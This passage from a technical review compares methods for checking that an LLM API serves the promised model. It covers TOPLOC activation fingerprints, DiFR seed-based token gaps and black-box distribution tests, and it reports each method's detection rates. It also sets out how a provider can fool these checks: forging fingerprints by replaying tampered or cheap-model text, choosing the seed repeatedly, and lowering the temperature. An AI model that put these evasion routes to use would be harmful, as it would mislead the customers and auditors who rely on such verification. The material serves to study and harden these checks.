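- the median mantissa difference is above 8 steps.

The January 2025 paper gives the exponent limit as 90, and its pseudo-code compares this limit with the number of mismatches. Read literally, this rule would pass a fingerprint with 90 wrong exponents out of 128. The limit makes more sense as a minimum of 90 matches, which allows 38 mismatches. This reading fits the limit of 120 for fp32, a more stable format that should have a stricter rule, and the software library also reports matches.

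Ong and colleagues set the limits somewhat above the worst errors in honest runs, rather than deriving them from a target false positive rate. In one test of honest runs, the provider and verifier each used an Nvidia A100, a single RTX 4090 (a consumer graphics card), or two 4090s that split the model's matrices between them (tensor parallelism). All nine pairings passed every time, with 400 prompts, 512 new tokens per answer and three models of 8 to 10 billion weights. Another test tried all nine pairings of three attention kernels, also without a rejection.

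| Statistic | Limit | Worst honest run, chips and parallelism | Worst honest run, attention kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponents that differ | 38 | 20 | 28 |
| Mean mantissa difference | 10 | 6.30 | 4.64 |
| Median mantissa difference | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The 28 mismatched exponents occurred even when both sides used the same kernel, FlashAttention 2, so replay noise alone can reach almost three quarters of the exponent limit.

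These tests are weaker evidence of a zero false positive rate than they seem. The attention-kernel results were among the data used to set the limits, and the limits were set above the worst honest run, so an honest run was very unlikely to fail. A separate test provides better evidence, as four models all passed when checked against themselves on 2,000 prompts with 2,048 new tokens each.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (July 2025) describes a three-day project in which 1,253 graphics chips, from consumer cards to data-center hardware, generated four million answers using an updated version of TOPLOC. The company reports a false positive rate of 0.000925%, or 37 penalties in four million samples, and says that checking took a median of 25 times less computation than generating. It does not say how it knew that the 37 penalized contributors were honest, or whether anyone tried to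 cheat. A loose tolerance also makes a low false positive rate easy to achieve, so the figure is weak evidence of how many cheaters would be caught.

### The 100% accuracy claim

Ong and colleagues claim to detect unauthorized changes to the model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy. To test model changes, they generated text with Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion weights), INTELLECT-1 (10 billion) and Gemma 2 (9 billion), then checked each model's fingerprints against all four. Every fingerprint passed against its own model and failed against the other three. These models differ greatly from one another. If two unrelated models each had their 128 largest entries at random positions in a vector of 4,096, they would share only about four positions, and the rule requires 90 matching exponents.

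TOPLOC tests prompt tampering by adding a hidden instruction to the provider's input and leaving it out of the replay. One instruction told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement when asked about health, another to avoid the subjects of homelessness and poverty, and a third, much shorter, to always praise tacos. The check detected all three instructions on all three models tested. The hidden text changes the activations of every token after it, so the check can detect tampering even when the visible answer looks normal.

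For precision, they compared only fp32 and bf16:

| Provider | Verifier | Fingerprints that pass |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | fp32 | 100% |
| fp32 | bf16 | 100% |
| bf16 | fp32 | 0% |
| bf16 | bf16 | 100% |

The only precision cheating TOPLOC detected was a provider that promised fp32 and ran bf16. A provider that runs fp32 when the reference is bf16 passes the check, but this doesn't harm the customer.

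Catching bf16 with an fp32 reference is also unusually easy. The fp32 mantissa has 16 more bits, which the verifier fills with zeros in the bf16 values, so one bf16 step equals 65,536 fp32 steps. Even if the provider did the entire calculation in fp32 and rounded only the final activations to bf16, the mean difference would be about 16,000 fp32 steps, far above the fp32 limit of 256. The closest bf16 run in the experiments had a mean difference of 27,892 fp32 steps. This is 0.43 bf16 steps, far below the limit of 10 that applies when the reference is bf16. The test mainly detects that the provider's numbers have fewer digits, and a provider that quantizes its weights but still computes its activations in bf16 would not reveal itself in this way.

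### Text from a cheaper model

Ong and colleagues point out that the fingerprints do not cover sampling, so a provider could generate the answer with a small model, run the large model over the finished text in a single pass, and send valid fingerprints. They call this speculative decoding, although in the usual form of that technique the large model also accepts or rejects the small model's proposals.

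Such a provider still needs the memory for the large model, but it can save computation, contrary to what Karvonen and colleagues argue, because a single pass is cheaper than generation. If generating with the small model costs a tenth as much as generating with the large one, and the single pass costs a quarter as much, the provider spends about 35% of what it would spend honestly. Prime Intellect's updated version tries to prevent this by also checking the random choices made during sampling.

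Ong and colleagues note that a customer might also abuse the system by searching for prompts that cause many near-cancellations early in the computation. The errors could then grow over a long answer until an honest provider fails the check and pays the penalty.

### Does TOPLOC detect quantization?

Language models are usually served in a 16-bit format, so it matters more whether TOPLOC can tell an 8-bit or 4-bit model from a bf16 reference. Ong and colleagues report only preliminary experiments on fp8. They could separate batches of fp8 and bf16 generations, but the margin was small, and they expect reliable detection only if the provider and verifier use the same chips and attention kernel. They suggest that the verifier may have to use its own computation to estimate how unstable each text is and adjust the tolerance to match. They did not test KV-cache compression.

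Karvonen and colleagues, who introduced DiFR, write that TOPLOC uses a single global threshold for all models and that this approach fails to detect minor deviations such as quantization. This contradicts TOPLOC's headline claim if "precision" in that claim includes 8-bit and 4-bit models. It does not contradict the measurements, because Ong and colleagues obtained their 100% with fp32 and bf16, while Karvonen and colleagues were concerned with 4-bit weights and an fp8 KV cache under a bf16 reference. The TOPLOC paper's own position on fp8 is close to that of Karvonen and colleagues.

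Small deviations pass because the limit on the mean difference, 10 bf16 steps, amounts to a change of 4% to 8% in an activation, depending on its mantissa. In an example for the software library, Ong and colleagues multiply all activations by 1.01, and the mean difference is between 1 and 2 steps. The largest values could therefore be off by several percent in every fingerprint without being flagged. Rounding a weight to fp8 changes it by at most about 6%, and many of these errors cancel when a neuron adds up thousands of products.

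The limits have to be this wide because the verifier judges each fingerprint separately and must accept the worst honest one on any permitted hardware. A typical honest fingerprint is much closer to the reference, and the average mantissa difference stayed around 1 step over 2,000 queries. If a quantized model consistently produced a difference of 4, it would pass every individual check, although its average over a few dozen fingerprints would be clearly abnormal. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced the fixed limits with a classifier trained on averages of the same signal, the classifier detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens.

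Ong and colleagues also want to prevent secret fine-tuning, which a provider might use to bias a model's answers. But every substitute they tested was a separately trained model, so they provide no evidence that TOPLOC would detect a lightly fine-tuned copy of the right model.

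## DiFR: how many tokens it takes to spot quantization

TOPLOC checks each fingerprint separately, so its limits must be wide enough to pass the worst fingerprint from an honest provider. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", which averages the mismatch over many tokens before checking it. One version, Token-DiFR, uses only the text and the random seed used to generate it. The other, Activation-DiFR, uses a fingerprint of the activations, as TOPLOC does, and needs far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR.

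### Recomputing a random choice

Above temperature zero, the serving software picks tokens at random, so an unlikely token could come from a bad model or from chance. The software generates its random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. A verifier who knows the provider's seed can work out which token the reference model would have picked with those numbers.

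The calculation depends on how the software samples. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, uses the Gumbel-Max trick. It draws a random number gᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit zᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total:

sᵢ = zᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here T is the temperature and gᵢ = −log(−log u), where u is uniformly random between 0 and 1. With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability. Once the seed fixes the noise, the choice depends only on the logits.

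The verifier replays the text, adds the same noise to the reference's logits, and measures how far the provider's token c falls short of the winner:

gap = maxᵢ(zᵢ + T · gᵢ) − (z_c + T · g_c)

The gap is 0 if the reference would have picked the same token. Gaps measured at different temperatures are comparable because the temperature multiplies the noise, not the logits.

Here is an invented example with three tokens and T = 1, in which the provider secretly runs a quantized model.

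| Token | Noise | Reference logit | Reference total | Quantized logit | Quantized total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| C | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The reference picks A and the quantized model picks B, so the gap is 5.2 − 5.1 = 0.1. If the provider had returned C, the gap would be 2.1, which rounding could hardly explain. Without the seed, the verifier would know only that B has a 39% chance of appearing, so it would have no reason to be suspicious.

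If the noise is instead 0.9, −0.3 and 0.4, both models pick A and the gap is 0, although the quantized logits are as wrong as before. Most tokens are like this. For Llama 3.1 8B, Karvonen and colleagues found that honest runs matched the reference's choice at about 99% of tokens, and a 4-bit version matched at 92%. The difference is only visible in an average over many tokens.

Serving software usually discards the least likely tokens before sampling. If the reference would have discarded the provider's token, the gap is infinite, so Token-DiFR caps all gaps at a maximum value. In some tests, a good cap reduced the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. A cap near the 99.9th percentile of honest gaps worked well for quantization. A much higher cap worked better for rare bugs, because the evidence comes from a few large gaps.

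*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) names Ollama and Hugging Face's library as programs that sample without Gumbel-Max. They lay the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw one random point, and pick the token it lands on. A small change in one token's probability then moves the boundaries of every token after it. With Gumbel-Max, a change in one logit affects only that token's total, so honest runs agree more often. In lab tests in *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026), the line method caused 2.1 to 2.6 times as many disagreements between provider and verifier as Gumbel-Max.

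### Projecting the activations

Activation-DiFR compares the activations themselves, in compressed form. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which has k rows that are perpendicular to each other. The provider multiplies its activation a by P and sends the k resulting numbers. The verifier does the same with the reference's activation â and computes the distance

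d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

With four entries and k = 2, the rows of P could be (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). If the provider's activation is (1, 2, −1, 0.5), it sends 1.25 and −1.25. If the reference's activation is (1.1, 2, −1, 0.5), the verifier gets 1.30 and −1.20, and d is about 0.07. The true distance between the activations is 0.1. A random projection from D entries to k shrinks squared distances by a factor of k/D on average, here one half, so larger errors still tend to give larger d. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a modest number of random projections approximately preserves distances up to this scaling, even between vectors with thousands of entries.

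TOPLOC ignores small activations because runtime noise can turn a stored zero into 0.008, which changes the exponent completely. Activation-DiFR measures distance instead, so the same noise counts as a difference of only 0.008 and the method can use every entry of the activation. The verifier does not need the provider's sampling seed.

### What they tested

Karvonen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The reference was vLLM in bf16 on one Nvidia H200 chip, at temperature 1. For each model they ran nine configurations:

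- the reference itself;
- four honest variants: vLLM on four H200s that share the model, on one A100, and on four A100s, and Hugging Face's library on an H200;
- four wrong ones: 4-bit weights, an fp8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1, and the wrong seed.

DiFR also simulates a bug that, in 1% of cases, picks a random token from the 2 or 32 most likely. Each configuration answered 2,000 chat prompts with up to 512 tokens each. The paper describes this as about a million tokens, but its score tables list fewer, from roughly 0.4 million for Llama to 0.8 million for Qwen3-8B.

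DiFR used half of the tokens to choose the cap and train a simple classifier on average scores, and the other half for testing. Each test batch was drawn at random from the whole pool of tokens for one configuration, so a result for "300 tokens" refers to 300 tokens scattered over many answers, not to one answer of that length. A single 300-token answer probably provides less evidence, because tokens within an answer are more alike. Some texts, for example, are so predictable that every model writes the same words.

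### How many tokens

The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, with the honest vLLM runs on different chips pooled together. It gives both the ordinary AUC and a stricter version that only considers tolerances with a false positive rate below 1%. Chance is again about 0.5.

| Method | Tokens | 4-bit weights: AUC | 4-bit weights: AUC below 1% FPR | fp8 KV cache: AUC | fp8 KV cache: AUC below 1% FPR |
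|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| Token-DiFR | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| Token-DiFR | 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Activation-DiFR | 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| Activation-DiFR | 2 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
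| Activation-DiFR | 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| Activation-DiFR | 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

DiFR reports that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, and that Activation-DiFR does so within 2. When the AUC covers only false positive rates between 0 and 1%, the values are 0.977 and 0.985. If this stricter AUC was rescaled in the usual way, which fits the reported numbers, 0.977 means that Token-DiFR catches about 95% of the 4-bit batches on average over that range. A verifier who can falsely accuse honest providers only once in 100,000 requests would need more tokens.

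For the fp8 KV cache, 8 tokens with activations provide about as much evidence as 3,000 without. Activation-DiFR needs up to 20 tokens to detect it reliably on this model, but only about 4 on Llama 3.1 8B with k = 8. Token-DiFR typically needs 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The ordinary AUC can also be misleading. With Activation-DiFR and a single token, it is 0.85 for the wrong seed, even though the seed has no effect on how the model computes activations for a given text. The classifier is probably detecting the chip, because the wrong-seed runs all used one H200 while the honest pool mixed several setups. Karvonen and colleagues warn that such hardware differences can slightly inflate their detection rates. The stricter AUC for the wrong seed is 0.51, about what guessing would give.

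Sharing the seed also blocks a simple way to cheat. A verifier without it can measure cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the provider's tokens under the reference, which a 4-bit model raises slightly. A provider can offset this increase by lowering the temperature, which makes the text more predictable. When the temperature of a 4-bit model was lowered to 0.89, cross-entropy detectors fell to near chance. Token-DiFR still worked, and the average gap for Llama rose from 0.04 to 0.05 because the provider now differed from the reference in both quantization and temperature.

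### Bytes per token

To compare Activation-DiFR with TOPLOC, Karvonen and colleagues varied how many numbers each method sends per token and how many of every 32 tokens it covers. The table gives the fewest bytes per token each method needed to detect an fp8 KV cache at a given AUC, always with a false positive rate below 1%.

| Model, provider's chip → verifier's chip | AUC | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
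|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 → H200 | 0.999 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 → H200 | 0.999 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 → H200 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 → H200 | 0.999 | 7.3 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 → H200 | 0.9999 | 30 | 54 |

Activation-DiFR sends fewer bytes in every row, about half as many when the chips match and about 80% fewer in one of the mismatched cases. The abstract gives the reduction as 25–75%. The calculation counts one byte per number sent, so at full bf16 precision the byte counts in both columns would double.

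At least on this model, a verifier gains more from using the same chips as the provider than from switching from TOPLOC to DiFR. Activation-DiFR needs 26 times as many tokens to reach an AUC of 0.999 when the provider moves from an H200 to an A100, and TOPLOC on matching chips needs fewer tokens than Activation-DiFR on different ones.

### The honest runs that looked quantized

Honest runs looked nearly the same across all chips and both software libraries on the two smaller models, but not on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table lists how often each run chose the same token as the reference, along with the average and 99th percentile of the gap.

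| Run of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Same token | Average gap | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: vLLM, one H200 | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Honest: vLLM, four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Honest: vLLM, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Honest: Hugging Face, one H200 | 95% | 0.06 | 2.26 |
| fp8 weights, one H200 | 97% | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| fp8 KV cache, one H200 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights, one H200 | 93% | 0.05 | 1.35 |

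Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest pool because they looked like an fp8 KV cache. The average gap in those runs is in fact three times that of the fp8 KV cache. It is also slightly larger than that of 4-bit weights, so judged by the average gap alone, the correct model at the correct precision looks worse than a 4-bit copy.

The A100 run stayed in the pool, even though its average gap equals that of the fp8 cache and its 99th percentile is higher. An fp8 model on the same kind of chip as the verifier comes closer to the reference than the honest model does on a different kind. The test can still separate these runs, probably because the A100 run differs from the reference less often but by larger amounts. Its top 0.1% of gaps are above 4, compared with 1.8 for the fp8 cache. Once the large gaps are capped, the test depends mainly on the number of differences,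 and the fp8 cache has more of them.

What the verifier can detect depends on where the authors draw this line:

- If only runs with the reference's chip and software count as honest, Token-DiFR detects all of the wrong configurations, including the temperature of 1.1, within a few thousand tokens.
- If all vLLM runs count, it still detects the fp8 cache but no longer the temperature, even with 10,000 tokens. It also misses the simulated bug that picks from the top 2 tokens, unless the verifier replaces the plain average with one that keeps only the most extreme gaps.
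- If the Hugging Face runs count too, the fp8 cache also becomes hard to detect. The 4-bit weights remain easy to detect in all three cases.

Whether undeclared 8-bit cache quantization can be distinguished from noise on this model therefore depends on a decision about Hugging Face's library, and that decision cannot be made from the measurements.

There is reason to think that more than rounding was involved. DiFR used a copy of vLLM's sampling procedure for the Hugging Face runs, so the sampler is not the cause. It leaves open whether the mixture-of-experts design or a software detail is responsible. DiFR also lists 808,000 tokens for the Hugging Face runs and 628,000 for the reference. If both sets cover all 2,000 prompts, the Hugging Face answers were 29% longer on average, while for the two smaller models the totals agree to within half a percent. A different seed alone changed the total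 by about 6%. Rounding noise changes which words appear, but there is no obvious reason it would make answers much longer. The exclusion may therefore have been right, though DiFR based it on the size of the gaps and not on an identified fault.

Instead of pooling honest setups, a verifier could compare each provider's output with a run on the same setup. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* describes experiments with dozens of setups in which nearly all results were exactly reproducible within a fixed setup, and the differences between setups were consistent rather than random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reaches a similar conclusion for vLLM and Hugging Face's library, and argues that an auditor can recompute the output exactly if the provider records the right information about each run. On this view, a provider should declare its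 software and chip along with its precision. The Hugging Face runs would then need no tolerance, but the verifier would need a copy of every setup it accepts, and the provider would have to disclose details such as which requests shared a batch.

### The same test on an open network

Fanucci and El Hassani use the same gap in a working network that pays independent operators to generate text for training a model with 9 billion weights. The operators hold 161 accounts and choose their own hardware and precision. They must sample with noise that the network's coordinator fixes in advance, and the coordinator pays only for tokens that match the reference's.

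They count matches only at positions where the likeliest token has a probability below 99%, so their rates are lower than those of Karvonen and colleagues. In lab tests, honest runs on five types of chip matched at about 98.6% of these positions, and their rates differed by at most 0.06 percentage points. A model with fp8 weights matched at 96.3–97.0%, and one with 4-bit weights at about 85.5%. A single answer was enough to identify fp8 weights with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.997.

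The fp8 KV cache, however, was barely detectable, with an AUC of 0.55. This is hard to reconcile with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that it lowers the match rate from 99% to 97% on both 8-billion-weight models. Fanucci and El Hassani count matches and ignore the size of the gap, which loses information, but their measure would still show a two-point drop. They used a different model, and their software for rounding the cache may also differ. For now, a verifier cannot assume that Token-DiFR detects an fp8 cache on a new model without testing it there.

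They also point out that the match rate limits how far the provider's distribution can be from the reference's. If TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions at a given position, the probability of a mismatch satisfies

TV ≤ P(mismatch) ≤ 2·TV / (1 + TV)

The 4-bit model mismatches at 14.5% of the uncertain positions, so its average distance from the reference is between about 8% and 14.5%. A minimum match rate in Token-DiFR therefore sets the ε in Zhou and colleagues' definition of integrity, which allows the served distribution to differ from the contracted one by at most ε. The provider does not have to report any probabilities, but the bound assumes that it uses the noise as instructed.

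The network requires at least 90% of uncertain tokens to match, so fp8 weights pass and 4-bit weights fail. The operators chose this threshold because their training method corrects for the remaining mismatch and the payment rule makes mismatches cost money. But any other change that affects fewer than a tenth of the uncertain tokens, such as a light fine-tune, would also pass.

If the rules permit 4-bit weights, the verifier needs a different reference. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* applied Token-DiFR with a full-precision reference to 4-bit versions of three small models, some made from files that an attacker had altered to misbehave only after quantization. The test flagged the honest models as well as the altered ones. After calibration on a clean model of the same precision, it flagged every altered model tested and none of the honest ones. Calibration removes the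 permitted drift from the comparison, as replaying through the provider's exact quantized file would, but the verifier must know which precision the provider is using.

### Spot checks without a seed

At temperature zero there is no random choice to recompute, so the gap is the highest logit minus the logit of the token the provider returned. A customer can run this check on any openly published model without the provider's help. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues ran it on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per company. For comparison, they ran bf16, fp8, fp8-cache and 4-bit versions on their own machine.

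Groq's score fell between those of bf16 and the fp8 cache, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of fp8, the precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to use an older chat template, the fixed text that wraps a conversation before the model reads it. DiFR suggests that this explains much of their difference, and therefore treats a high score as evidence of a different specification and not of a worse model. An outdated template and a heavily quantized model can give similar scores, so a customer who sees only the score cannot tell which one caused it.

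A provider could also run the correct model only for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the provider to accept a seed and disclose its sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues note that the verifier can then check any logged request, even long afterward. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them, uses the random numbers differently. For this case, Karvonen and colleagues propose a version of the test in which the provider records how it chose each token, but they have not evaluated it.

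A verifier without the hardware to run a large model can have another company compute the reference. The software package *token difr* suggests using the hosting company Fireworks, after checking that its version of Kimi K2 agrees with the API of Moonshot, which makes the model. The verifier must then trust the company that computes the reference.

### What a valid fingerprint proves

An activation fingerprint shows that the reference model produces these activations when it processes the text, but not that it generated the text. Rinberg and colleagues call such methods "proofs of reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". A provider can therefore forge a fingerprint by running the correct model over text from any source.

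Forging can save a provider computing time, because a model can read a finished text in a single pass faster than it can generate one. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a single pass processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation, and Rinberg and colleagues estimate three to ten times. Karvonen and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that forging saves nothing on the grounds that running the correct model takes the memory and computation the provider was trying to avoid.

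Let c be the cost of generating with the cheaper model and v the cost of the single pass, both as fractions of the honest cost. The provider saves money whenever

c + v < 1

With v between 0.2 and 0.33, any substitute that costs less than about two thirds as much as the original is profitable. A 4-bit copy is near this limit. Fanucci and El Hassani calculate that on one consumer card, a 4-bit model would earn 59% more per second than an honest one if their network paid for every matching token. That puts c at 0.63 or less, so the total with forged fingerprints would be at most 83–96% of the honest cost. That saving may not be worth the risk. A substitute with a tenth of the weights would save far more.

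The provider has to keep the correct model in memory somewhere, but it doesn't need a copy on every machine. One machine that processes text three to five times faster than it generates it can produce the fingerprints for several machines that run the cheaper model.

The argument does not apply to providers who cheat for reasons other than cost. For example, a provider might add a hidden instruction to the prompt to promote a product. TOPLOC detected such instructions in tests, but the provider can generate the answer with the instruction, run the same model over the finished answer without it, and send the fingerprints from the second run. The verifier replays the input from that second run and finds nothing wrong. The extra pass raises the provider's costs by a fifth to a third, which may be little compared with what the promotion earns. The same method works for a provider that edits answers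 by hand, or generates ten and returns the one it prefers.

Token-DiFR closes most of this gap because the text has to consist of the tokens the reference would have picked with the given noise. An answer written under a hidden instruction would contain many tokens that score far below the reference's picks. A provider could still draft with a cheap model, use the same noise, and have the correct model replace each token that does not match. But it would have to regenerate the rest of the text after every correction, which amounts to honest speculative decoding. The customer would get the answer they paid for, with no substitution left to detect.

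Token-DiFR can only do this if the provider cannot choose the seed. Otherwise the provider can keep trying seeds until it gets an output it likes, and that output will pass with a gap of zero. In Fanucci and El Hassani's network, the coordinator commits to a secret for each version of the model before anyone generates text, and derives the noise from that secret. An ordinary customer can get the same protection by choosing the seed and sending it with the request. Even then, the provider can pick either token whenever two are nearly tied, because the test has to allow small gaps.

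## Judging a provider from its text alone

An ordinary customer sees only the text of the provider's answers and cannot fix the random seed or demand activation fingerprints. If the model is openly published, the customer can generate comparison answers from the same weights. A single answer cannot show whether the provider is running the correct model, because at temperature 1 even that model writes something different each time. The customer has to collect many answers and test whether they fit the reference model's probability distribution.

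### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, a standard tool of statistics. The customer sends the same prompts several times to the API and to the reference, then tests whether both sets of answers could come from one distribution. Counting identical answers does not work, because two long answers almost never agree word for word. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If k is that count, the test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

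MMD = (average k within the reference's answers) + (average k within the API's answers) − 2 · (average k between the two sets)

Suppose the reference answers a prompt with "the red fox" and "the red dog", and the API answers with "the old dog" and "an old dog". The two answers in each set agree at 2 positions. The four cross pairs agree at 1, 0, 2 and 1 positions, which averages 1, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both sets came from the same distribution, the MMD would average 0. To see whether 2 is unusually high, the customer shuffles the answers between the two sets at random, recomputes the MMD, and repeats this hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an MMD of at least 2.

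For a single prompt, the expected MMD works out to

Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²

where Pᵢ(v) and Qᵢ(v) are the probabilities that the reference and the API put token v at position i. The test therefore compares how often each token appears in each place and ignores combinations. A model that writes "red fox" or "old dog" half the time each would look identical to one that writes "red dog" or "old fox". A single extra character at the start of every answer, on the other hand, moves everything after it and makes two identical models look different.

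Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the share of altered models it detects, at a false positive rate of 5%. Their prompts were 25 Wikipedia fragments in five languages, and they sampled 10 answers of up to 50 tokens for each. Across five models and several alterations (8-bit and 4-bit weights, fp16 in place of fp32, and a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in word choice), the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling fp16 from fp32. When the reference and the API otherwise ran at the same precision, it also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts were not.

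In their mid-2024 audit of 31 commercial endpoints, Gao and colleagues accepted both fp32 and fp16 as legitimate and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both references. A customer who permits 8-bit serving could add an int8 reference in the same way. But each added reference gives a substitute another chance to pass, and a model can be quantized to int8 in many ways.

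Two of the audit's results show that a flag is only loosely connected to precision. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. In the published samples, all of Perplexity's continuations of one book title give the same publisher and year, while the reference continuations vary. Gao and colleagues describe Perplexity's distribution as lower-entropy, which a temperature below the requested 1 could produce even with the correct weights at full precision. The provider Together disclosed that it quantized, yet it passed every test. Liang is a co-founder of Together, but Gao and colleagues state that no provider saw the results before publication. These results are two years old and are weak evidence of how either company serves models today.

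### One answer per prompt

Sending the same 25 prompts ten times each creates a pattern that a provider could notice, and a provider that noticed could route those requests to the correct model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, proposed a test that sends each prompt to the API only once, so it can use ordinary questions:

1. The customer gets one answer from the API and generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the reference.
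2. Each answer gets a score. For every token, the customer looks up its rank in the reference's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm, and averages over the answer. An answer whose tokens rank 1st, 3rd and 2nd scores (0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/3 ≈ 0.60.
3. The customer finds the API answer's percentile among the 100 reference answers. If it scores higher than 83 of them and ties with 4, the percentile is 83% plus a random part of the 4%, say 85%.
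4. After 100 prompts, the customer tests whether the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the reference model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference's answers, so the percentiles are uniform. A model that picks unlikely tokens a little too often pushes them toward 1. The final step uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which sorts the n percentiles and adds up their squared distances from perfectly even spacing:

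ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

With four percentiles of 0.40, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95, even spacing would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, and ω² is about 0.20. Significance at the 5% level requires roughly 0.46, so four prompts would not be enough even though all four percentiles are above their evenly spaced values.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that send a fraction q of requests to a quantized copy, and averaged each test's statistical power over q from 0 to 1. A test that can't detect the substitution would score about 0.05 from false alarms alone. Each of the two tests was limited to 100 API answers of up to 30 tokens, at temperature 0.5.

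| Quantized copy | Rank test, chat prompts | Gao's test, chat prompts | Rank test, code prompts | Rank test, math prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.136 | 0.297 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.593 | 0.532 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.093 | 0.253 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.360 |
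| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.059 |

No method reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The rank test scored 0.049 for both, meaning it flagged them about as often as it would have flagged the correct model. The 4-bit copies were easier to detect, but detection depended on the prompts. The rank test's score for 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.392 on chat to 0.136 on code, while its score for 8-bit Llama doubled on math problems.

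Larger changes were easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues added hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safety training, and the rank test scored at least 0.858 on each. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

Quantization is hard to detect in text because random sampling hides it. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, both tests check whether text is consistent with the reference's distribution and don't use a shared seed. Suppose quantization raises the probability of one token from 50% to 51%. A customer needs 22,500 samples to measure that shift at 3 standard errors from text alone, whereas a check that uses the seed could detect it within a few hundred tokens if runtime noise is small.

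Zhu and colleagues also tried both tests on commercial services, using a copy of each model on a different graphics chip as an honest control. Both tests had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but on the control Gao's test gave false alarms in 8–14% of trials, depending on the model, and the rank test in 6–9%. Zhu and colleagues count these as passes because they flag an endpoint only when its alarm rate exceeds 50%. With 500 trials per model, though, the excess for Gao's test is too large to be chance, so it comes from either the different chip or the test's calibration.

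Gao's test flagged Hugging Face's hosted Mistral in every trial because each answer was missing a space at the start. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged 21% of trials, close to the rank test's 19%. Both tests flagged two providers of Llama 3.2 3B in at least 94% of trials, but they don't show why.

### The Berkeley audit

Cai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the methods a customer might try first to detect a quantized substitute. They trained four kinds of text classifier to tell a model's answers from those of its fp8 or int8 copy, using 10,000 training answers for each version. Accuracy across four models ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy.

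Asking the model about itself did no better. Models gave their family name and developer, but they reliably answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or precision. A provider can also write a false identity into the model's hidden instructions.

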